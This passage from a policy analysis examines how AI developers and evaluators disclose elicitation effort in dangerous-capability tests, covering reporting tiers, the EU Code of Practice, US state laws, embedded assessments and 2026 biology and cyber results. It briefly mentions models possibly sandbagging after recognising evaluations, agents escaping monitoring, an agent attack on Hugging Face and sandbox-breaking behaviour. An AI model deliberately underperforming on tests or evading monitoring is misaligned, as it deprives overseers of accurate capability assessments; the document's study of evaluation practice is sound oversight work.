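Structured evaluation cards also reveal disagreements between reported scores. For 98.2 percent of the pairings of model and benchmark in Evaluation Cards, only one party has reported a score. Of the 181 groups of scores in which several organisations reported the same measurement, 94 showed differences of more than 5 percent. If the settings were reported, readers could begin to investigate whether a difference came from the prompt, the token limit or something else, but 94 percent of the temperature settings are missing, so they usually can't. Some of the 94 differences may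 also be due to chance, since the system applies the same threshold to every benchmark and doesn't account for sampling error.

The objection to checklists is that authors will fill in every box and tell the reader nothing. The original version of *EvalCards* uses the term "compliance washing" for the broader problem of developers satisfying a rule with incomplete or flattering disclosures. Dhar and colleagues have regulation in mind, but a journal's checklist could have the same effect. For example, an author could answer VERSIO-AI's item 11 with "standard prompting", and an automated check would mark the field complete even though nobody could repeat the test from that description.

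Even careful people write entries that are uninformative or misleading. In the sample factsheet for HumanEval by Bordes and colleagues, the entry for baseline models reads "Performance varies by model", followed by a warning about prompt formatting, but it names no model. The EvalCards for Qwen3 and Gemini have a subtler fault. Dhar and colleagues couldn't establish how the developers had prompted the models, so they put the scores under "alternative prompting". A reader who saw only the card would conclude that the developers had used something other than a zero-shot prompt, but nobody outside the developers knows whether they did.

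Some evidence suggests that authors complete the easy items and skip the informative ones. *Frontier Lag* cites an audit that checked 159 papers from leading medical journals against another checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM. Of these papers, 96.9 percent named the model version, about half gave the exact prompt, and only 15.1 percent dealt adequately with the randomness of the model's answers. The audit measured only adherence, so it can't show whether the papers would have been worse without a checklist. Dhar and colleagues propose studies to test whether readers can spot unsupported claims from a card and to measure how long the card takes to write. Until someone runs them, the case for any of these formats rests mostly on plausibility.

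The objection is probably strongest against fields that accept any text and weaker against fields that require a number. "Set-ups tried: 12" is hard to write as boilerplate. It can still mislead, because one team might count every change of wording while another counts only new scaffolds. A usable field would need a definition of a set-up, a link to the log behind the number, and separate entries for "none", "not recorded" and "withheld". On the EvalCard for OLMo 2, "N.A" in the zero-shot column could mean that the developer never ran the test that way or that it never published the result, and that distinction matters a great deal when disclosing effort.

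Adding an optional field wouldn't achieve much by itself. Evaluation Cards already has an optional field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. Developers could fill it in within seconds, but it is empty throughout the collection. The system assigns no grades and doesn't penalize blanks, so developers lose little by ignoring the field. A journal that adopted VERSIO-AI could send back papers with an incomplete checklist. If someone added hours and attempts to the checklist, the journal could require those too.

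## Public disclosure, confidential disclosure and legal duties

A journal can return a paper with an incomplete checklist, but a developer publishes its own model report without needing an editor's approval. If the developer leaves out the hours its staff spent on elicitation, readers depend on someone with more power over the company, such as a regulator or an auditor, to obtain them. A developer willing to disclose the hours must still decide whether to give them to the public, to a group of trusted experts or to a government office that keeps them confidential.

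### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biological safety evaluation by who should see them. The scheme came from expert discussions held by the Forum and reflects preliminary thinking among its member companies. Information goes to a wider audience only if there is high confidence that it won't help someone cause harm or draw attention to ways of misusing AI. The table shows the items most relevant to elicitation.

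| Tier | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The type of evaluation; full methods for public benchmarks; the models tested; participants' expertise and experience with AI; main findings; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks: government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | In-depth methods; detailed interpretation of results; "model enhancements", such as scaffolding and fine-tuning |
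| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer or a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities; data used to train the model for a biology benchmark; private datasets |

STREAM recommends that developers publish their elicitation techniques, except for methods that would help attackers. The Forum calls elicitation techniques "model enhancements" and withholds the whole category from the public.

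The experts behind the scheme disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation techniques. According to a footnote, many favoured it, but there was not enough consensus to put the techniques in Tier 1. The footnote also suggests that developers could publish an estimate of their effort, such as hours spent, along with general principles such as the use of tools. The Forum is therefore open to developers publishing this estimate but, like STREAM, doesn't require it.

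The Forum's scheme is less clear about general descriptions of technique. Its table puts "high-level model enhancements" in Tier 2, but the footnote allows high-level principles to be disclosed publicly. Under the scheme, evaluators who use public benchmarks should also report their methods in full, which would seem to include the scaffold. A developer could justify disclosing a lot or very little, depending on which passage it cited.

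The right tier can also depend on the result. Some of the experts wanted more transparency across all categories when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim and the evaluators have found no capability for attackers to exploit. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private. The most information would then be public when readers most need to know about effort, since a low score may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard to elicit the capability.

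Trusted networks also need a channel for sharing what they withhold from the public. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes a group that resembles such a network, since it meets by invitation and does not publish its membership list. But participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and they must not share exact prompts or ways around safeguards. An evaluator therefore could not use the meetings to share an unpublished elicitation log. The group could still influence which effort figures evaluators publish, because it plans a shared template for reporting evaluations.

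### What the case for withholding covers

The argument for withholding elicitation details from public reports is that a full account shows readers how to get more out of a model, and those readers may include attackers, commercial rivals and people who may train their next model to suit the test. On this view, the details should go only to people who can be trusted with them. This is a good argument for protecting recipes, meaning the actual jailbreak, prompt, scaffold code or fine-tuning data behind a score, but a much weaker one for protecting quantities such as hours, token budgets and the number of variants tried.

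Figures on elicitation effort help attackers less than a published jailbreak, which anyone can copy. An attacker who reads that a team tried 40 scaffolds in 300 hours doesn't learn how to build one. Token budgets are a little more useful, because an attacker who knows that a model succeeds only beyond 30 million tokens won't give up at 10 million. But AISI has already judged results of that kind fit for the public and published them.

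Disclosing how little effort a successful attack took can be hazardous. From a report that "two people got past the safeguards in three hours", attackers would learn that a released model is an easy target. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme places even a statement that a model is exploitable in Tier 2, even if it names neither the model nor the method. A developer would have good reason to withhold the time taken until it had fixed the weakness. The Forum suggests that evaluators might share specific vulnerabilities more widely after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months, and the same delay would suit effort figures.

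If developers withheld only the alarming effort figures, any reader, including an attacker, could infer that a missing figure was alarming. Publishing every figure after the same delay would reveal less.

Disclosing the elicitation method from a failed test is less dangerous than disclosing one that worked, but it can still do harm. A scaffold that gets one model to a score of 20 percent might get its successor to a much higher one. AISI found that elicitation methods often fail to transfer between models, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

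Trade secrets are a separate concern. The Forum's trusted networks include other AI developers, so secrecy from competitors can't be the main reason for putting elicitation techniques in Tier 2. But companies still have techniques and data to protect. The scaffold that elicits a model's best performance in a safety test may resemble the one in the company's coding product, and good fine-tuning data is expensive to produce.

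Hours and counts reveal much less. A rival might learn roughly how many people a company assigns to testing, and might infer something about its budget from a compute figure. Reporting ranges, such as "500 to 1,000 hours", would hide most of this while still distinguishing a long search from a short one. A low figure is not a trade secret merely because it might embarrass the company.

The worry about training to the test applies mainly to questions, grading rules and scaffolds. A developer that has them can train a model to do well under those conditions. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it might instead train the model to refuse or fail the known questions while leaving the underlying ability intact, so the score would no longer measure that ability. Outside evaluators therefore have good reason to keep some tasks private, as SecureBio does. But this worry is a poor reason for a developer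 to withhold details of a test it wrote itself, since it already has what it needs to train against that test, although other developers could still exploit the details.

Publishing that testers tried 40 scaffolds doesn't give anyone material for training a model. But a published count could become a target. A developer judged on it might run 200 trivial rewordings of one prompt to raise the count, which is another reason to publish a general description of what the attempts varied.

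### What the EU Code sends to the AI Office

A regulator can receive recipes as well as quantities without making either public. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Developers who don't sign must still comply with the act and show that they do in some other way.

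The rules on elicitation are in the safety and security chapter, whose text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models and, unlike STREAM, sets a standard for the testing itself. Under Appendix 3.2, developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk of underestimating the model, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they have in mind, and test the model with tools and scaffolds like those its users will have.

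Appendix 3 doesn't specify how capable those attackers are. The chapter's glossary does describe one group of outsiders who might attack the developer's own systems, as about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A similar profile for people misusing the model would let regulators compare a developer's elicitation hours and compute with an attacker's resources.

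Under Appendix 3.4, testers should have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the score. They should also have adequate staff and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

Developers report on all this in what the Code calls a Model Report. This is a document for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, and it differs from the public model reports that STREAM grades. The public may get only a summary:

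| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the public summary must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | A description of how the developer elicited the model | Nothing specific |
| Testers' access and resources | A description for internal teams and outside evaluators | Nothing specific |
| Inputs and outputs | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | Nothing specific |
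| Results | All results relevant to understanding the risks | A high-level description of the risk assessment's results |
| Evaluation strategies | A detailed description on request | Nothing specific |

Developers may redact the AI Office's copy of their Model Report only where national security law requires it. They must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards from that summary. They may send the report to the AI Office as a public link or through a secure private channel.

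Even the AI Office might not learn how much effort went into elicitation. The Code requires a description of testers' resources but doesn't require figures, so a developer could simply write that its team had adequate time and staff. The description also covers only the resources the team received, not how it used them. A team given four weeks might spend three repairing the automatic grader. Neither Appendix 3 nor the measure on documenting evaluations mentions the number of set-ups tried.

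The AI Office can ask for more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026 and include requests for information and access to models. A request for the elicitation log would fill most of these gaps if the developer had kept one. The Code also expects developers to update a Model Report when they have reason to think its safety case no longer holds, for example because evaluation methods have materially improved. A new elicitation technique could therefore require a developer to reconsider an old score.

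This may not help customers or outside researchers, because the Code's measures on submitting Model Reports and publishing summaries don't provide for the AI Office to tell the public whether it thought the elicitation was adequate.

### State laws in the United States

Three American states have enacted comprehensive laws on the most advanced AI models: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws share a core template, with Illinois closely following the other two on definitions, thresholds and structure. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

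All three laws require large developers to adopt a risk management framework and publish transparency reports, according to Latham & Watkins's comparison of the laws. In Illinois, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover, among other things, the assessment of catastrophic risks and the use of third-party evaluations. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, a developer must publish a transparency report and must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The duty to summarise an assessment doesn't by itself require a developer to disclose staff hours or the number of set-ups.

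Illinois's law is also the first in the US to require an annual audit by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from self-reporting by developers to independent verification. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the audit checks compliance with the section of the act that requires the framework.

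The audit could therefore cover elicitation where the developer has made promises about it. If a company commits in its framework to matching attackers' resources, an auditor could ask for the hours and compute figures that show it did so. A company that promises only "appropriate testing" would give the auditor much less to check, so companies could reduce their exposure to the audit by promising less. The act also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing audit results, and some conclusions about elicitation might become public as a result.

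### What a useful attestation would say

An auditor or regulator that has seen the withheld details could publish an attestation, which is a statement of what it saw and what it concluded. This would let a developer keep its prompts and scaffold private while giving readers more than the developer's own word.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure about an outside assessment: no information, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary report and a detailed report. They warn that stating only that an assessment took place can create a false sense of security. For example, a developer could truthfully write "An independent organisation reviewed our elicitation procedures" even if the reviewer spent only an hour on the work or thought the procedures were very poor.

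Suppose a developer reports a score of 12 percent on a private biology test and withholds its scaffold. It has said that it would strengthen its safeguards at 60 percent. A useful attestation might read like this invented example:

> From 4 to 15 May we read the developer's log of 46 set-ups and 200 transcripts. The log records about 900 staff hours. We reran the final set-up on 100 questions the developer had not used for tuning, and it scored 14 percent. We then spent five days trying to improve it and reached 17 percent on another 100 unused questions. We did not see the fine-tuning data. We think a skilled team with another month could raise the score somewhat but would be very unlikely to reach 60 percent. The developer paid for our time but could not change our conclusions.

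The attestation contains no prompts or code. The fresh questions address the risk that the developer tuned its scaffold to particular items, and the five days of further work give some evidence about whether the developer's effort was sufficient. That work produced no clear improvement, since a rise from 14 to 17 percent on samples of this size could easily be chance (the standard error of the difference is about 5 points). Readers also learn that the reviewers couldn't check the fine-tuning, which is where a better-equipped attacker might succeed.

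The 900-hour figure is less reliable than the rest because the reviewers took it from a log kept by the developer's staff, who could have exaggerated their hours or left out failed attempts. Reviewers could look for missing attempts by comparing the log with the company's computing records, since an unlogged run would still have used tokens. The hours would be harder to verify, though interviews with the people who did the work might expose a large exaggeration.

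### Embedded assessments and the freedom to publish

Reviewers need access to a developer's internal records to write such a statement. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get the kind of access employees have to a company's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators on these terms. Charnock and colleagues described in September 2026 how this might work.

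Their proposal is mainly about the risks of AI that companies use internally, such as agents that escape monitoring. It doesn't cover tests of a finished model before release, because evaluators can usually do those through an ordinary remote connection. But it suggests that embedded evaluators could examine documents including "evaluation transcripts and elicitation logs", which would let them check how hard a developer had searched for a good set-up. The developer would also have to give them any further information they asked for, or explain its specific reason for refusing.

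Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see it in advance and have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redactions mattered to their conclusions. The limits on redaction resemble those proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A developer could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

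"Commercially sensitive" is open to interpretation, and a developer might try to apply it to staff hours or compute. Developers and evaluators could avoid this by agreeing at the start that evaluators may always publish certain figures, such as total hours, an approximate range for compute and the number of set-ups tried. The developer could still keep the prompts and code confidential.

The proposal also considers an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings but not of the assessment's purpose and dates. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part. But developers would probably use the clause when the findings were worst, and the attestation would then confirm only that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues ultimately call for guarantees that developers can't block publication.

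The assessments so far have given developers more control than that. In July and August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. The evaluators did explain how significant the redactions were, and disclosed that they couldn't query the model involved.

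METR's Frontier Risk Report draws on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR could publish it without the companies' approval. METR acknowledges that the report leaves out some supporting context and doesn't mark every omission. Unmarked omissions would be a particular problem for effort figures, because readers couldn't tell whether a figure was withheld or never recorded.

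## What published reports disclose

Auditors and embedded evaluators may eventually see a developer's elicitation log, but most readers have only the published report. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues graded three model reports against the STREAM checklist: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports between April and June, before STREAM appeared in August, so the grades show what developers disclosed without the checklist.

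### Grading three reports from 2025

Reed and colleagues picked companies that had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risks and had written enough about those tests to be graded. Some other developers had published no report on their leading model, or too little to compare, so a wider sample would probably have scored lower.

Most of the tests had two initial graders, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had only one because time was short. After all three authors agreed on the grades, they sent the grades and their reasons to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. A company could still get credit for a detail it withheld for security reasons if a third party had attested to it.

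The paper describes STREAM as having 28 criteria but gives its overall results out of 23, apparently because some criteria on the checklist can't apply to the same test. Three apply only if people mark the answers, and another three only if software does. Three more apply only if the developer compares the model with human experts, and two only if it doesn't. The most that can apply to one test is therefore 28 − 3 − 2 = 23. For a multiple-choice test with no human comparison, none of the six marking criteria apply, which leaves 28 − 6 − 3 = 19.

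| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench questions, the report's best result | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests, the report's best results | 5 of 19 |
| All three | Best grade on each criterion from any test | 16 of 23 |

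The last row shows how much the companies could have improved their reports by adopting one another's disclosure practices. For example, all three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human experts' scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic both included.

No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, stating what results would have changed the conclusion, and describing the elicitation in full. Since 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied by some report, the elicitation criterion apparently didn't earn even half a point in any of them. That is harsh, because the reports did contain some basic information. STREAM gives no credit when a single minimum item is missing, so a report could have failed because it lacked one sentence about how testers sampled the answers.

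Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld details that would help attackers or that had commercial value. This could explain a missing scaffold or fine-tuning dataset, but it is a poor explanation for missing minimum items, because stating that one answer was scored per question reveals nothing sensitive. They also suggest that developers hadn't thought about these items, which seems more likely for the simplest ones.

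### One virology test, two formats

The comparison also includes a case in which the test format changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI's o3 report used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent, which suggests that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. SecureBio later ran both models in the format it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent.

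Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have reached its ceiling and so could no longer separate the two models. A ceiling at 59 percent would be surprisingly low, and OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format wasn't the only difference. Chance is a less likely explanation for SecureBio's result. If both scores cover all 322 questions in the published test, the gap is 9 points and its standard error is at most about 4.

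SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might affect the comparison, as it did for ProtocolQA when it replaced multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones. Readers could then have treated the tie as a result for one format only.

Extra elicitation might not have exposed the problem. If the easier format had reached its ceiling, forty different prompts might all have scored near 59 percent, and a developer could have mistaken that plateau for the limit of the model's ability. Evidence that a score has levelled off is useful only if the test can still measure improvement.

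### Biology tests in the newest reports

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but all three companies have since replaced the models in the study's sample several times. Google released three Gemini 4 models in nine days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so the grade for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence of what Google discloses now. The 2026 examples below are individual tests by developers and outside evaluators. They show which kinds of figures are published, but they can't show that a whole report omits something.

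Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main results. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

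Participants do much of the eliciting in an exercise like this, so reporting the 16 hours discloses how much time people had for elicitation. If all 32 participants used the full period, they spent a combined 512 hours with the model. That total excludes any work Anthropic's staff did beforehand on prompts and tools, which could have made those hours much more productive.

Anthropic also disclosed that the teams had "significant operational issues", which it attributed partly to its products and the model's tools, and not necessarily to the model's ability. Many such problems would be spurious failures in METR's terms, so the low feasibility scores might understate what the teams could have achieved with working software. Readers can infer the probable direction of the error from this disclosure, but to judge its size they would need the number of hours lost or the results of a second exercise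 with the faults repaired.

The rise from 8.4 to 15 working days rests on graders' estimates, and better tools or more experienced participants could have contributed to it. A developer could help readers separate these effects by reporting whether the tests of both models used the same software, time limit and kind of team.

OpenAI's newest report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), groups its biology tests by the risk threshold they help to assess and puts additional tests under a separate heading for information only. This helps readers see which scores mattered to the decision. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the description of one test, Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results for the test from seven academics.

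Those details are useful because unpublished results are unlikely to be in the model's training data, and with only 21 items, one unusual experiment could shift the score noticeably. But they describe the test, not the effort spent eliciting the model's capabilities. A team that let the model search the literature and check its calculations might get better predictions on the same items.

Elicitation effort matters even more when a score falls. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that results on OpenAI's tests for its High biological threshold were slightly lower than before. The drop could be due to chance, a slightly weaker model, less time spent adapting prompts to it, or more frequent refusals. thezvi worries that the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. A record of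 the testers' elicitation effort could help readers assess some of these explanations. If it showed that testers had reused the older model's prompts, for example, a reader would give the drop little weight.

### What SecureBio received from OpenAI

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator SecureBio, covers the same model and describes the evaluators' access in a few sentences. They got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted their final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

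The evaluators had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, more than the six for GPT-5.5 but fewer than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum. The dates also show that the evaluators had only a week with the versions closest to release, which the accurate but less specific "three weeks' access" would have hidden.

SecureBio tested one underlying checkpoint with several sets of safeguards. Some versions had all the safeguards that ordinary users would face. Another had the biological filters turned off, and a "railfree" version had neither the filters nor the model's own biological safeguards. A railfree version makes it much easier to tell a refusal from a lack of ability, a distinction that had been a problem in the GPT-5.5 tests.

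With its filters disabled, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test, also with filters disabled. Disclosing that the filters were disabled without naming the version could therefore mislead readers about the model's safeguards.

According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of the model underlying Mythos 5.2, and that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Readers can therefore infer that METR's findings on AI research are more likely to overstate the released model's ability than to understate it. The testers' names alone are much less informative. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names METR, the UK's AI Security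 Institute and Frontier Design as pre-release testers, but the names don't show how long each tester had or what it could try.

### Cyber tests and repeated attempts

Cyber tests produce more numbers than biology exercises, partly because software can run them repeatedly and count the successes. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test covers 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them and Opus 5.5, with safeguards disabled, found 81.3 percent.

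With so many items, the standard error of the difference is only about 1.2 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap, but a difference in elicitation could. If engineers had tuned the search tools while working with Mythos 5.2 and then reused them for Opus 5.5, that would have put the older model at a disadvantage that no confidence interval reflects. The report also needs to list the safeguards for each model. If it states only that Opus 5.5 ran without them, readers can't tell whether refusals lowered the Mythos score.

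OpenAI published results for single and repeated attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests the ability to work out how a program functions without its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 percent. OpenAI also said it measured its highest cyber scores without the safeguards in the released product.

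Sol succeeded in 55.9 percent of single attempts and solved 68.7 percent of tasks within four attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 96 percent within four (1 − 0.441⁴). Its failures were concentrated in tasks that it kept failing, so a fifth or sixth attempt with the same set-up would probably have added little. A different scaffold or a larger token budget might have added much more, but repeating one set-up can't show whether it would.

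The UK institute spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without the safeguards that public versions have, completed it in all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

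Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs at a median cost of $429. An infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run early. Reporting that run separately was the right choice, because counting it as a failure would have lowered the score from 100 to 92 percent for a reason unrelated to the model.

The institute also disclosed that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers had intended, although the models still had no login credentials. The result therefore shows what the models can do from a foothold inside the network, but not whether they could have got in from outside. The institute plans to test both starting positions in the next version. Anyone comparing a later model's score with these results will need to check which version and starting position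 the later test used.

Readers hardly need to know how hard the institute worked on elicitation for the two Astra models, because both completed the test and more effort could only have made them faster or cheaper. Effort matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. Suppose Sol had 12 attempts and a true success rate of one in ten. It would fail all 12 about 28 percent of the time, but an attacker who made 30 attempts would have a 96 percent chance of at least one success. How reassuring Sol's result is therefore depends on the number of attempts and the token limit.

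The institute warned that the scores show only the models' minimum capabilities, and that their real capabilities are probably greater. Its earlier warning that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens is more useful, because other testers can act on it by raising the token budget and measuring the result.

### The five fields in 2026

Set against the five fields of elicitation effort, the most informative of these disclosures look like this:

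| Field | Disclosure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| People's time | 16-hour tasks in the Mythos 5.2 exercise, quoted by thezvi | Participants' time with the model |
| Compute | Median of $168 a run on Zero Energy, reported by Engadget | Final runs |
| Iterations | 12 runs on Zero Energy; up to four attempts per task on SRE-Bench | Repeats of a test |
| Access | SecureBio's dates and the safeguards on each version of GPT-6.2 Astra | What the evaluators could test, and when |
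| Expertise | A team of phage experts in the Mythos 5.2 exercise | Knowledge of the subject |

Only the access entry closely matches what the proposals ask for. The other figures are real, but a careless reader could easily misread them. The 15 hours of a typical Zero Energy run are the model's running time, not a researcher's working time. At the median price, 12 runs would cost about $2,000, which is probably a small part of what the institute spent on the test, given that it took five months to build. The table doesn't include the number of different set-ups that testers tried.

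Some fields in existing proposals are also becoming harder to fill in. TecAdmin reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2, always reasons before it answers, and that Anthropic tells users to leave out temperature and two other sampling settings. Outside testers therefore have no temperature to report, although Evaluation Cards lists it among the minimum details needed for a rerun. If the form accepted "fixed by the provider" as an entry, readers could tell this case from an omission. Testers can still choose the reasoning effort, which matters more.

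### Corrections after publication

Model reports can also contain mistakes about elicitation effort, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish change logs that show some of them. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Six days later, it corrected the stated token budget for one test from one million tokens to unlimited.

A reader of the original version might have assumed that the score would rise with a bigger budget. With an unlimited budget, a low score can't be explained that way, so the same score means something considerably different.

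In June, two days after publication, Anthropic made two corrections of this kind to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the change log, one added an acknowledgement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) contributed to the virology test used for the first of Anthropic's two biological thresholds. The other changed from "max" to "high" the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business.

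The second correction also shows that Anthropic tried more than one effort level, since it couldn't otherwise know which did best. The highest setting didn't produce the highest score, and the same was true of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who runs only the maximum setting can therefore underestimate a model.

On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in its GPT-6 Astra report that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and had added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The report also keeps the old results, so readers can compare a later model with Astra on the same version of each test and are less likely to mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

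Change logs make a report more trustworthy only if the company finds its own mistakes. An outside reader could hardly have found the token-limit error, since the figure was plausible and Anthropic held the run logs. Errors in staff hours or the number of set-ups would be just as hard to spot.

### What companies promise about elicitation

Developers also make promises about testing in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

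This resembles the pattern in the STREAM grades, where the best practices of three companies together satisfied far more criteria than any one report did. In both cases, a company could improve substantially by doing what a competitor already does. Unlike the STREAM grades, however, the frameworks' rating rewards written commitments, and a company may do much more or much less to elicit its models than it has promised.

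Few promises about elicitation are easy to check against a published report. For example, readers can't check the commitment to match attackers' resources without figures for both sides. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, participants spent at most 512 hours in total with the model, while ten people working full time for three months would spend about 5,200. The exercise is only one of Anthropic's tests, and it is reasonable to measure what people can achieve in 16 hours, but that can't by itself show what a patient group of attackers could do.

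Anthropic's 2025 rule was more precise. Anthropic stated in its report on Claude Opus 4.1 that its policy required a comprehensive new assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The second condition covers cases where an old score has become too low because people have learned better ways to use the model, even if nobody has retrained it.

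"Six months' worth" could mean that six months had passed, which a reader could check from the date of the last full assessment. It could also mean the improvement that methods typically bring in six months. To check that, a reader would need to know which new methods Anthropic's staff had found and how much those methods raised scores. This information would come from the same kind of log that shows how hard a team searched before a single test.

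The rating found that most companies qualify their commitments to important actions with phrases such as "as appropriate", which makes it hard to say what would count as a breach. It also found that some companies had weakened commitments when revising their frameworks, without a change log or a stated reason. Under California's law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

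## Which disclosures make effort comparable, and which are missing

Readers could check more of these promises if developers published the details recommended in existing proposals. But the proposals cover different parts of elicitation effort. The table compares five of them on the five fields of effort and on three further disclosures: what happened to discarded attempts, the rule testers used to decide when to stop, and evidence that more effort would have added little.

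"Required" means a report must include the item to follow the proposal in full. "Encouraged" means the proposal recommends the item, illustrates it in an example, requires only part of it, or has evaluators record it without requiring them to publish it.

| Disclosure | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | METR (2024) | International Network | Audit Cards | VERSIO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's time | Encouraged | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent |
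| Compute | Encouraged | Absent | Encouraged | Required | Encouraged |
| Iterations | Encouraged | Absent | Encouraged | Absent | Absent |
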